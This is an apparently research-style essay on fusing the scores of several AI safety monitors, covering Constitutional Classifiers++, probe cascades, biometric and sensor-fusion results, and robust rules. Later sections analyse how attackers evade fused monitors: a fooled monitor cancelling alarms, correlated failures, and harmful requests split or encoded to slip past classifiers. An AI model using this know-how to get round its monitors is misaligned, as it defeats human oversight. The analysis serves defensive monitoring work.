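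Over all 21 pairs, averaging missed a mean of 235 requests and the any-trip rule missed 236. Averaging missed fewer requests in 13 pairs and more in eight. Six of those eight include Llama Guard 3, the weakest of the seven monitors. In the 15 pairs without it, averaging missed a mean of 207 requests, compared with 225 for any-trip. In the six pairs with it, averaging missed a mean of 303, compared with 264 for any-trip.

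Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The two rules are only three requests apart in one pair, and the 95% confidence interval for the best any-trip pair runs from 145 to 180 misses. The comparison also favors fusion more than an operator's real choice would, because the operator could use one good monitor and drop the other. Only one averaged pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed fewer requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and no any-trip pair did. Adding more monitors didn't help the any-trip rule either, as all seven together, held to 1%, missed 184 requests.

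Even the one success is uncertain. It is the best of 21 pairs, and picking the best result after the fact tends to overstate it. It beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone by 20 requests, but two measurements of gpt-oss-safeguard alone differ by nine (153 by a majority of three runs, 162 in a separate test of several thresholds).

Weaker monitors gain more from being paired. Averaging scores beat the better monitor of the pair in seven pairs, and in six of those, each monitor alone missed at least 245 requests. The any-trip rule beat the better monitor in only one pair. An operator who can't run gpt-oss-safeguard or WildGuard therefore has more reason to fuse scores than one who can.

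### What a weak monitor does to an average

Averaging ranks can let a weak monitor prevent an alarm even when the strong monitor gives a request its highest rank. Suppose two monitors are independent on harmless prompts, and a rank of 0.9 means a request looks more suspicious than 90% of those prompts. For any threshold c of at least one half, the average of the two ranks exceeds c for a share 2(1 − c)² of harmless prompts. Setting this share to 1% gives c = 0.929. A request with the highest possible rank, 1, from the strong monitor then still needs a rank of at least 0.859 from the weak one to be flagged.

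Llama Guard 3 rarely ranks these requests that high. It misses 272 of the 344 even at a threshold that flags 10% of harmless prompts. If the two monitors' ranks are correlated on harmless prompts, c must be higher, and the weak monitor must rank the request higher still. At the extreme, it must place the request in the top 2%, where Llama Guard 3 misses 309. The six averaged pairs that include Llama Guard 3 missed between 296 and 307, which falls between these two counts.

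Averaging ranks therefore works much like the all-must-agree rule with loose thresholds. Fisher's method, which in effect multiplies the p-values, doesn't require agreement. For two independent monitors at a total false positive rate of 1%, it flags a request when the product is below about 0.0013. If a strong monitor places a request in the top 0.13%, the method flags it whatever the weak monitor's score.

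Equal weights are a separate problem. *Circe* is a method for scoring a language model's own answers by fusing several signals. *Circe* (2026) proves when a weaker bell-curve score can improve a stronger one. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the separations of the stronger and weaker scores, meaning how many standard deviations the average harmful case lies above the average harmless one. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores within each class. With the best non-negative weights, the weaker score helps only if

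δ₂ / δ₁ > ρ

Equal weights need more. The average of the two scores has a separation of (δ₁ + δ₂) / √(2(1 + ρ)), which is larger than δ₁ only if

δ₂ / δ₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

| Correlation | Ratio needed with the best weights | Ratio needed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At a 1% false positive rate, Llama Guard 3 catches 7% of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 56%. If their scores followed bell curves, the separations would be about 0.8 and 2.5, a ratio of 0.34. That ratio is too low for equal weights to improve on gpt-oss-safeguard alone at any correlation in the table. If the scores were independent, the best weights would raise detection from 56% to 61%, while equal weights would lower it to 50%.

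The averaged ranks actually detected only 11%. The bell-curve figures are rough, especially for a monitor whose scores cluster near 1, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using ranks reduced detection more than weighting the monitors equally did. Karne's experiment is a fair test of averaging ranks but a poor test of the likelihood-ratio rule, which would give Llama Guard 3 little influence and let a very high score from the other monitor trigger an alarm.

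Ordinary averages can also hide a strong signal. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes an email filter that scores links, headers, text and attachments separately. One mode takes an average weighted 0.35 for links, 0.30 for headers and 0.25 for text. If a link scores 100 and the headers and text score 0, the average is only 39.

The filter's default is therefore noisy-OR, which treats the calibrated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ as independent chances that the email is malicious:

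p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Noisy-OR is a compromise between the two rules. A single probability of 95% makes the combined probability at least 95%, as under the any-trip rule, but two probabilities of 50% also combine to give 75%. Like the any-trip rule, noisy-OR ignores evidence of harmlessness, because a low score can never reduce the combined probability.

### Fusing a probe with a classifier

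Anthropic built score fusion into a system meant for live traffic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system has two monitors that check for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the protected model. The other is an external classifier, a separate language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 that judges each reply together with the prompt.

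They tested combinations on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the safeguards, using only people whose attempts had never served as training data. Every system had a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. To fuse two monitors, they took a weighted average of the log-odds z₁ and z₂:

z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer than either did alone, and fewer than a more expensive pair of external classifiers. Log-odds are better than ranks for averaging because they have no upper limit. A probability of 99.99% is 9.2 in log-odds, which outweighs a probability of 1% (−4.6) from the other monitor.

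Cunningham and colleagues attribute the gain to the two monitors using different information. On the attack attempts, the Haiku classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's than with another external classifier's, although all three monitors were trained on the same data. This explanation is plausible, but rank correlation doesn't show how often two monitors miss the same attack at a strict threshold.

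They also chose α on the test data. An α of 0 or 1 gives one of the single monitors, so a pair tuned this way can't do worse than either monitor on the same data. But tuning probably explains little of the result, since equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The lack of an any-trip baseline is a more important limitation. The experiment is good evidence that fusing two strong, complementary monitors beats using one, but it doesn't show that the any-trip rule would have gained less from the same pair.

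The production version weights the probe's score 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The false positive rate was therefore at most 0.05%, since some of those flags may have been correct.

They also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

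| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then fused scores | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to show that fusion made the system harder to break. At the third-row cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is unsurprising. The fused system also refused more traffic than that cascade, which alone could make it catch more. The reduction in computation is much clearer.

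The first row shows a limit of every combination rule. Attackers beat the older pair of classifiers by spreading a harmful request across pieces of code, or by having the model answer in coded language, so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. If both scores are low, the any-trip rule and score fusion will probably both miss the attack. The exchange classifier avoids this problem because it reads the prompt and reply together before producing a score.

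### How cascades decide and what they cost

In a two-stage cascade, let c₁ and c₂ be the costs per case of the cheap monitor and the expensive one, and e the share of cases that the first sends to the second. The average cost per case is

c₁ + e·c₂

Running only the expensive monitor costs c₂, so the cascade is cheaper whenever e is less than 1 − c₁/c₂. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, e is close to the first monitor's false positive rate. A looser first threshold catches more harmful cases, but it also raises the false positive rate and therefore the cost.

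The formula reproduces two of Anthropic's figures. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and sends on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The probe uses almost no compute, so sending on 5.5% of traffic gives a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

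If the second monitor must confirm each alarm, the cascade follows the all-must-agree rule. The second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms but can't recover its misses. Suppose the first monitor detects 95% of harmful cases and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second detects 90% and flags 0.1%. The two rules would give:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade with confirmation | 85 to 90% | at most 0.1% |
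| Any-trip | 95 to 100% | 5 to 5.1% |

The exact figures depend on how much the monitors' mistakes overlap. The cascade's low false positive rate gives the operator room to loosen the second threshold. Anthropic's engineers instead loosened the first, so that the small classifier sent the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage.

When the probe passes a case to the classifier, Anthropic's final system adds the two monitors' log-odds, so the probe's evidence still counts in the decision. The result differs from full score fusion only for cases that the probe scores below the cutoff but the classifier would have scored high enough to flag anyway.

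In the two-threshold cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, the probe and the language model make separate decisions. A probe score above the upper threshold raises an alarm on its own, as under the any-trip rule, but a score between the two thresholds raises one only if the language model confirms it.

On a weighted error that counts false alarms in ordinary traffic most heavily, the probe alone scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.0%. Using the probe and consulting Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either alone. Another setting still beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which by the cost formula means consulting Flash on about 2% of cases. Consulting Flash more often than in the best setting raised the error. This makes sense because the probe was more confident on each additional case sent to Flash, and Flash's verdict replaces the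 probe's instead of adding to it.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The error bars overlapped in most settings, and Kramár and colleagues drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one quantity, but choosing the lowest point on the curve still makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

They didn't test an any-trip rule on the same pair, but each monitor's false positive rate puts bounds on the rule's rate. On ordinary short prompts, Flash had a false positive rate of 0.3% and the probe 0.7%, so the any-trip rate must be between 0.7% and 1.0%. On harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, Flash's rate was 14.1% and the probe's was 6.7%, so the any-trip rate must be between 14.1% and 20.8%. An any-trip rule would have caught at least as many attacks as either monitor, but at these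 thresholds it would also have raised more of the false alarms that the weighted error penalizes most.

A cascade can also fail because the first monitor gives low scores to the cases it misses. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests this on a benchmark for detecting money laundering. On one dataset, the first-stage detector found 56.8% of illicit transactions, and 84.8% of its alarms were correct. Transactions within a chosen band of scores then went to language models. On average over 14 combinations of model and prompt, the share of illicit transactions found rose only to 58.5%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell to 73.8%. Many missed transactions had scores similar to legitimate ones, so a band that included them would also have sent many legitimate transactions to the language model.

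### Averages, votes and maxima

In other recent tests, score fusion mostly beat cruder rules but beat the best single monitor less consistently. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) combined four models that judge whether requests with images are safe. Averaging their scores gave a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.799 over three benchmarks, compared with 0.779 for a majority vote. The best of seven single models did better, reaching 0.820 when asked directly and 0.826 with contextual calibration, but an operator might not know in advance which model to choose. The area under the curve is also a poor guide to detection at a strict threshold.

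A maximum of raw scores is the any-trip rule with one threshold for every monitor. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compared it with other rules for five detectors of AI-generated images:

| Rule | Area under the ROC curve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.963 | 71.9% |
| Average | 0.991 | 87.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.999 | 98.2% |

One detector raised 396 false alarms, and the maximum rule repeated all of them. The 26-point gap in accuracy between the maximum rule and logistic regression exaggerates the rule's weakness, because an operator could have set a stricter threshold for that detector. The gap is smaller when measured by the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the final threshold. The maximum rule still applies the same scale to every detector, so a version with a separate threshold for each might have done better. Logistic regression also had the advantage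 of training on the same kind of images as the test images.

Fusing scores adds little when one monitor already has most of the useful information. Gao compared three monitors for AI agents. One used only the agent's visible actions, one used only the model's activations, and one combined both. On 762 requests unlike those in the training data, with a false positive limit of 5%, the action monitor detected 62% of harmful cases and the other two each detected 71%. With a limit of 10%, the combined monitor detected 77.4% and the activation monitor 76.6%. Almost all of the combined monitor's gain over the action monitor came from the activations, so comparing only those two would overstate the benefit of fusion.

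In computer security, the choice of weights has mattered more than whether the system adds scores or takes their maximum. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested several rules for combining the signals of an attack-detection system. The last column gives the share of attacks among the ten highest-ranked alerts.

| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarms per day | Found in the top ten |
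|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Count of independent detectors | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The first and last rules detect about the same share of attacks, but the sum raises 13 times as many false alarms. The rarity weighting gives less weight to frequent signals, which are presumably weak evidence. Counting each detector once, instead of every rule within it, also removed most of the false alarms, probably because a detector's rules often respond to the same event.

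Among the ten highest-ranked alerts, which take the same analyst time under every rule, the maximum finds far more attacks than the unweighted sum. An unweighted sum can therefore be worse than acting on the strongest signal. The maximum detects only 16% of attacks, but it also raises hardly any false alarms, so comparing the rules by detection rate alone isn't fair.

The same study also trained two rules on three simulated runs and tested them on seven others. A learned likelihood ratio that assumed independent signals found 37% of attacks in its top ten, compared with 45% for rarity-weighted noisy-OR on the same seven runs. A trained combiner that didn't assume independence found 59%. The likelihood-ratio rule is optimal only when its ratios are right, and the version tested here fit poorly and did worse than a simple rule with sensible weights.

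### Intrusion detection and biometrics

Security researchers tested likelihood-ratio fusion long before AI monitors existed. In *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), Gu, Cárdenas and Lee recorded 30 minutes of web traffic at Georgia Tech, about five million packets. They used half to train their system and half to test it, adding web attacks until about one event in 1,200 was an attack. They ran three detectors on the traffic: Snort, which looked for the signatures of known attacks, and PAYL and NetAD, which looked for unusual byte patterns.

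Gu and colleagues ranked the eight patterns of alarms by likelihood ratio, a procedure Cárdenas had also described with Barreno and Tygar. They found that an alarm from PAYL alone should take priority over alarms from both Snort and NetAD without PAYL. A 2-of-3 vote ignores the first pattern and acts on the second. The any-trip rule acts on both, so it can't help an analyst who has time to investigate only one of them choose which. This finding depends on the attacks they added and on half an hour of traffic from one college, and a different mix of attacks could change the ranking.

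The biometric study is much larger and includes the any-trip rule. In *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2006) used police photographs and fingerprints in work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their programs, called matchers, decide whether two images come from the same person. A correct match corresponds to detecting a harmful case, and a false match to a false alarm. They had 64,867 people with a second set of images to match and 122,000 without. They set every rule to accept one false match in 10,000.

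| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | Consistently the most accurate |
| Logistic regression, product of false match rates, or best weighted sum | Usually almost as accurate |
| Sum of standardized scores | Good for combining fingers |
| Any-trip, with equal false match rates | Near the top |
| Sum of raw scores | Good only when the scores are alike |
| All-must-agree | Poor |

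The rules ranked in the order detection theory predicts, but the any-trip rule did better than Ulery and colleagues expected. On average, it beat the sum of raw scores, which uses more information. Their explanation is that fusion helped mainly when one matcher missed a person whom another recognized clearly, and less by combining weak evidence to rule out impostors. The any-trip rule handles such misses well because one clear match is enough.

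AI monitors may get fewer clear signals than fingerprint matchers do. The fingerprint matchers recognized 93 to 99.5% of people from a single finger at a false match rate of 0.01%. Karne's monitors caught 7 to 56% of the softened requests at a false positive rate of 1%. If most harmful requests look only slightly suspicious to every monitor, adding up the monitors' scores can help more.

The product of false match rates, a form of Fisher's method, is comparable to Karne's averaged ranks because both rules need only scores from harmless cases or, in biometrics, from impostors. In the biometric tests, it performed almost as well as the product of likelihood ratios, which also required Ulery and colleagues to model the scores of genuine matches. To calculate the false match rates, they still had to model the impostors' scores carefully, since a rate of one in 10,000 depends on the extreme end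 of the distribution.

The choice of what to combine often mattered more than the rule. These are the reductions in misses compared with the better matcher alone, using the product of likelihood ratios:

| Combination | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|
| Face and one fingerprint | 64 to 85% |
| Two different fingers | 48 to 90% |
| Two matchers on the same fingerprint | 8 to 33% |
| Two matchers on the same photograph | 10 to 13% |

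Ulery and colleagues tested how much dependence reduced the gains from fusion by pairing one person's scores with another person's, which makes the two inputs independent. Real pairs of a face and a fingerprint did almost as well as these artificial pairs, but real pairs of fingers did considerably worse. An operator can run the same check on AI monitors by pairing one monitor's score for a harmful request with another monitor's score for a different harmful request. If the artificial pairs are much easier to detect than the real ones, the monitors are missing the same requests.

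Two text guards on the same request are like two matchers on the same fingerprint. A probe and a text classifier are somewhat more like a face and a fingerprint because they use different inputs, although both still evaluate the same conversation. This fits Anthropic's result that adding a probe to the Haiku classifier helped more than adding a second text classifier.

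## Does score fusion hold up when an adversary adapts?

An attacker who knows that monitors are present can keep changing a request until it passes. Under the any-trip rule, the attacker must keep every monitor's score below its threshold. Score fusion only requires the total to stay below a threshold, so a very low score from one monitor can cancel another monitor's alarm.

Suppose three monitors give a harmful request log-likelihood ratios of +5, +1 and −7. The first monitor's score alone is 148 times as probable for a harmful request as for a harmless one. But the total is −1, a likelihood ratio of 0.37, so fusion treats the request as slightly more likely to be harmless. This is the right way to weigh the scores if the third monitor is working normally, but not if the attacker has fooled it, because its score then carries no information.

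For the three bell-curve monitors from earlier, these ratios correspond to scores of 3.5, 1.5 and −2.5. At a total false positive rate of 1%, the any-trip rule flags a request if any score is above 2.71, so it catches this one. The sum misses it because the scores add up to 2.5, below the threshold of 4.03. Only the sum flags the earlier case of three scores of 2.5.

Which rule holds up better therefore depends on what the attacker can do. If an attack lowers all three scores by 1, the sum detects 28% of harmful cases and the any-trip rule detects 12%. If it lowers one score to −2.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, the sum detects 4% and the any-trip rule detects 42%.

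Spam filters that add up a positive or negative weight for each word have the same weakness. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) tested eight such filters against a simulated spammer who knew the weights. The filters performed similarly on ordinary spam, but some deteriorated much faster than others under attack. All of them let every spam email through after the spammer changed 30 to 50 words per email.

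Averaging log-odds, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does, allows the same cancellation in principle, although paid attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in that system.

### A floor under reassuring evidence

The cancellation comes from an assumption in the likelihood ratio, which is that harmful cases will keep producing the scores they produced in the calibration data. An operator can build the possibility of an attack into the ratio instead. Suppose that, on a harmful case, an attack fools each monitor with probability ε, independently of the others, and that a fooled monitor's scores look just as they do on harmless cases. The probability of score s on a harmful case then becomes

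(1 − ε) × f(s | harmful) + ε × f(s | harmless)

Dividing by f(s | harmless) gives the new likelihood ratio, (1 − ε)L + ε, where L is the old one. The monitor therefore contributes

ln((1 − ε)L + ε)

to the total. However small L is, this can't fall below ln ε. With ε = 0.2, no monitor can subtract more than 1.61. The table applies the formula to the example.

| ε | Evidence from each monitor | Total |
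|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0, +1.0, −7.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.001 | +5.0, +1.0, −6.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.01 | +5.0, +1.0, −4.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.05 | +4.9, +1.0, −3.0 | +2.9 |
| 0.2 | +4.8, +0.9, −1.6 | +4.0 |
| 0.5 | +4.3, +0.6, −0.7 | +4.2 |

A larger ε weakens reassuring scores much more than it weakens alarms. The operator doesn't need to know ε precisely, since any value from 0.05 to 0.5 gives a clearly positive total here. The operator could estimate ε roughly from the share of test attacks that get past each monitor.

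The discount also applies to harmless cases, so it causes more false alarms unless the operator resets the threshold. Suppose one monitor mistakenly gives a harmless request +5 and the other two correctly give it −2 each. The plain total is +1, but with ε = 0.2 it is +2.4, just above the threshold of ln 10 (about 2.3) from the earlier examples.

As ε approaches 1, the formula ranks cases by the average of the monitors' likelihood ratios, which is the best rule for specialist monitors. The two rules match because a specialist behaves like a fooled monitor on every kind of harm except its own. The operator can therefore raise ε to move gradually from a plain sum towards a rule that acts much like any-trip.

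The formula fails when one attack fools several monitors together, because it gives each of them a separate floor. Suppose one monitor gives +5 and four others, all built on the same base model, give −7 each. With ε = 0.2, the formula reduces the +5 to about +4.8 and subtracts about 1.61 for each of the other four, so the total is −1.6. If an attack on that base model always fools all four, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. The operator should apply one floor to the whole group, which makes the total +3.2.

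More generally, the operator can assign a probability p(S) to each set S of monitors that an attack might fool and average over the sets:

L = Σ p(S) × (product of Lᵢ over the monitors not in S)

As with the earlier average over sets of responding monitors, the difficulty lies in estimating how common each set is.

### Other robust rules and what they cost

Clipping, a simpler version of the same idea, replaces any log-likelihood ratio below a chosen limit with the limit itself. Taking the median ignores extreme scores in both directions, and with three monitors it is the same as a 2-of-3 vote with a common threshold. An override keeps the plain sum but also acts when any one score is very high.

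The next table compares these rules for the three bell-curve monitors. The clipped sum counts scores below 0 as 0, which limits each log-likelihood ratio to −2 or more. The override acts if any monitor's score is above 3.09, a threshold that 0.1% of harmless cases exceed on each monitor. The middle columns show detection at a total false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows the false positive rate each rule would need to match the plain sum's 87% detection rate when there is no attack.

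| Rule | No attack | One monitor's scores look harmless | One score is −2.5 | Two scores are −2.5 | False positive rate needed for 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 87% | 49% | 4% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Clipped sum | 86% | 56% | 46% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Sum with override | 86% | 50% | 26% | 14% | 1.2% |
| Median | 74% | 47% | 45% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Any-trip | 56% | 42% | 42% | 24% | 6.5% |

Clipping barely hurts performance in this example and removes most of the damage from a single fooled monitor. Even the plain sum beats the any-trip rule if the fooled monitor's scores merely look like those of harmless cases. The sum fails badly only when the attacker can produce a score that is unusually reassuring even for a harmless case. The any-trip rule is best when the attacker fools two of the three monitors, because it needs only one that still works. The override recovers more than half of that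 advantage with far fewer false alarms.

With more monitors, the operator can use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. For five independent bell-curve scores, the trimmed mean is as precise as a plain average of 4.4 scores, and the median as a plain average of 3.5. If harmful cases raise each score by 1.5 standard deviations, a plain average of all five detects 85% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. At the same detection rate, the trimmed mean has a false positive rate of about 1.7% and the median about 3.8%. Both rules work poorly for specialist monitors because they discard the one high score that matters.

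Spreading the weights more evenly also limits the damage one monitor can do. Suppose harmful cases raise the best monitor's score by 3 and two others by 1 each. The optimal weights of 3, 1 and 1 detect 84% at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 4% if an attack makes the best monitor's scores look harmless. At the same false positive rate, equal weights detect 71% without the attack and 12% with it. Reaching 84% with equal weights raises the false positive rate to 2.9%, which is a large increase for little protection. In the spam test, the filter that held up best used logistic regression on 20,000 words, the largest vocabulary tested. Spreading the weight over more words may explain this, but the test didn't isolate that cause.

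### Faked fingerprints and faces

Biometrics researchers have tested score fusion against people who fake one trait. An impostor corresponds to a harmful case, so accepting one is a miss and rejecting a genuine user is a false alarm. A convincing fake fingerprint corresponds to a very reassuring score from one monitor.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* also simulated perfect fakes, using face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. It combined the two scores by likelihood ratio and set the threshold to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. Then it replaced one of each impostor's scores with a genuine user's score. The system accepted 10% of impostors with a fake face and about 70% of those with a fake fingerprint, even though their faces still didn't match.

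Actual fakes are less convincing. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) compared ten rules on images of actual fake fingerprints and faces, with each rule set to reject 2% of genuine users. The table shows the share of impostors that six of the rules accepted.

| Rule | No fakes | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
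|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, allowing for perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, allowing for imperfect fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Minimum score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |

The minimum rule accepts a person only if both scores are high enough, so it is the any-trip rule with one threshold for both matchers. It accepted the most fake fingerprints, although its structure should make it the most resistant to them. It also performed worst when there were no fakes. The shared threshold may be one reason, because it had to be low enough for whichever matcher gave genuine users lower scores. Separate thresholds might have done better, so this result is stronger evidence against a badly set any-trip rule than against any-trip rules in general.

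The results are also a reason for caution about the floor on reassuring evidence. The fourth rule in the table assumes, like the formula with ε, that a fooled matcher's scores look exactly like those of a genuine user. It accepted more fake fingerprints than the unadjusted likelihood ratio did. Actual fakes mostly scored between impostors and genuine users, and when Biggio and colleagues modelled that, the adjusted rule did better than the unadjusted one. The exact ranking is uncertain, however, because the results for fake fingerprints varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14 to 28 percentage points for these rules.

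Operators of AI monitors can make the same correction by recording the scores each monitor gives to attacks that have evaded it. Those scores would replace the scores for harmless activity in the second term of the formula.

### When an adversary controls the sensors

Sensor engineers usually study a different threat, in which an adversary takes over some of the sensors, called Byzantine sensors, and sends false reports. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, calculated how many Byzantine sensors would make fusion useless.

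Suppose every sensor has detection rate D and false positive rate F, and a share b of the sensors reverse all their reports. The fusion rule doesn't know which ones they are. The probability that a given sensor reports an alarm is then (1 − b)D + b(1 − D) when the target is present and (1 − b)F + b(1 − F) when it is absent. The difference between the two is

(1 − 2b)(D − F)

At b = 1/2 the difference is zero, so the reports contain no information and the best rule is to ignore them. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites a related result for large networks, where the probability of error still falls exponentially as sensors are added if and only if fewer than half are Byzantine.

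An alarm becomes weaker evidence long before that point. If D is 80% and F is 1%, an alarm from an honest sensor has a likelihood ratio of 80. When 10% of sensors reverse their reports, the ratio falls to about 7, and at 30% to 2.

The limit of one half applies to Byzantine sensors that always reverse both alarms and silences. If a Byzantine sensor reverses a silence with probability P₁ and an alarm with probability P₂, fusion becomes useless when the fraction of Byzantine sensors, b, reaches 1/(P₁ + P₂). For sensors that suppress every alarm but never reverse a silence, P₁ is 0 and P₂ is 1, so fusion keeps some value until the adversary controls every sensor. This second case resembles that of an attacker who only wants to avoid detection.

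A fusion rule can do better if it learns which sensors to discount. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, simulated 20 sensors that each made a mistake 10% of the time. The fusion rule examined their reports on ten successive events before deciding about any of those events, so it could compare each sensor's record with the others'.

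If Byzantine sensors always reverse their reports, a defender who can identify them can reverse those reports back. The attackers may therefore prefer to reverse each report with 50% probability, which turns it into noise. But the fusion rule also needs an estimate of how often they reverse. Kallas treats this as a zero-sum game in which the attackers choose the reversal rate, the defender chooses the estimate, and the payoff is the error rate. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, attackers who control nine of the 20 sensors should choose a reversal rate of 100% about as often as 50%, if the defender knows that number.

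| Byzantine sensors | Errors with a majority vote | Errors after removing suspect sensors | Errors with the game-theoretic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 1.6% | 0.014% | 0.012% |
| 8 of 20 | 12.6% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 9 of 20 | 27.9% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Each with probability 45% | 36.3% | 33.3% | 33.1% |

The gains are large when the defender knows the exact number of Byzantine sensors. In the last row, the number varies and often reaches half the sensors or more, and no rule helps much. Kallas derives the best rule for that row as a product with one factor per sensor, each a weighted average of the honest and Byzantine possibilities, which is the same structure as the floor formula.

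### Honest monitors with chosen inputs

The analogy with AI monitors fails because the attacker usually controls the input, not the monitors. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, calls a monitor "fooled" if it runs as intended but reaches the wrong verdict, and "compromised" if it may behave arbitrarily. A fooled monitor may be accurate again on the next request, so its past record is a poor basis for deciding when to distrust it. A single request can also fool all the monitors, so there is no reason to expect fewer than half to fail.

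Kallas describes a theoretical result closer to this situation, in which the attacker alters what honest sensors observe. If the attacker acts only when there is something to hide and the defender has a fixed limit on false alarms, the defender has one strategy that is best whatever the attacker does. Knowing which sensors the attacker had reached would not help the defender. The result holds as the number of sensors approaches infinity, so it offers little practical guidance for combining five monitors.

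Zanolini instead asks which sets of monitors an attack can fool together. For example, nine monitors could form a three-by-three grid, where each row is a family of models and each column is a source of evidence. An attack that fools one whole row and one whole column fools five monitors, which is enough for a majority vote to let a harmful action through. The same kind of attack could also get a harmless action blocked by making five monitors wrongly reject it, since only four would then approve it.

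A good rule must therefore reject some sets of five approvals and accept some sets of four. No weighted vote can do this for every such attack, but a rule based on the pattern of approvals can. It approves an action only if no single row and column together contain all the approvers. The four correct approvals pass this test because they form a two-by-two block, which one row and one column cannot fully cover.

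Zanolini then had twelve monitors decide whether to approve payments. Each monitor paired a small open-weight model from one of four families with one of three sources of evidence. Every attack that reliably made a monitor approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source and affected only the monitors that read it. The simplest rule that fits this finding approves a payment when the monitors that approve it cover at least two sources. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

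This is good evidence for giving monitors different inputs, at least where independent records exist. Monitors can check payments against invoices and supplier records, but a chatbot's monitors often have only the conversation. The test compared verdict rules, so it doesn't show how score fusion with a floor for each source would have performed.

### Forced alarms and shared misses

The any-trip rule has its own weakness, because an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling just one monitor. The attacker might want to stop another person's agent from finishing its work, or to bury reviewers in alerts so that they overlook a real one. Kallas gives an example from radio networks, where a device can falsely report that a channel is occupied to keep it for itself. If the network acts on any single report, one such device can block everyone else.

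Suppose an attacker forces one of the three bell-curve monitors to give a harmless case a score of 3.5. With the thresholds from the earlier table, the rules flag the case this often:

| Rule | Flags the harmless case |
|---|---|
| Any-trip | 100% |
| Sum with override | 100% |
| Clipped sum | 47% |
| Plain sum | 35% |
| Median | 11% |

Clipping and overrides make alarms harder to cancel, and for the same reason they make forced alarms more effective. An operator who fears both kinds of attack can put a ceiling on alarms as well as a floor under reassurance. If an attacker makes a share δ of harmless cases look harmful to a monitor, the monitor's likelihood ratio becomes

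((1 − ε)L + ε) / ((1 − δ) + δL)

This can't exceed (1 − ε)/δ. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 80, so an operator with a threshold of τ = 1,000 would never act on one monitor alone. If only one harmless case in 10,000 is manipulated in this way, the ceiling rises to 8,000 and a single strong alarm can be enough. An override acts on a single alarm, which a low ceiling prevents, so the operator has to decide which attack is more likely and which would do more harm.

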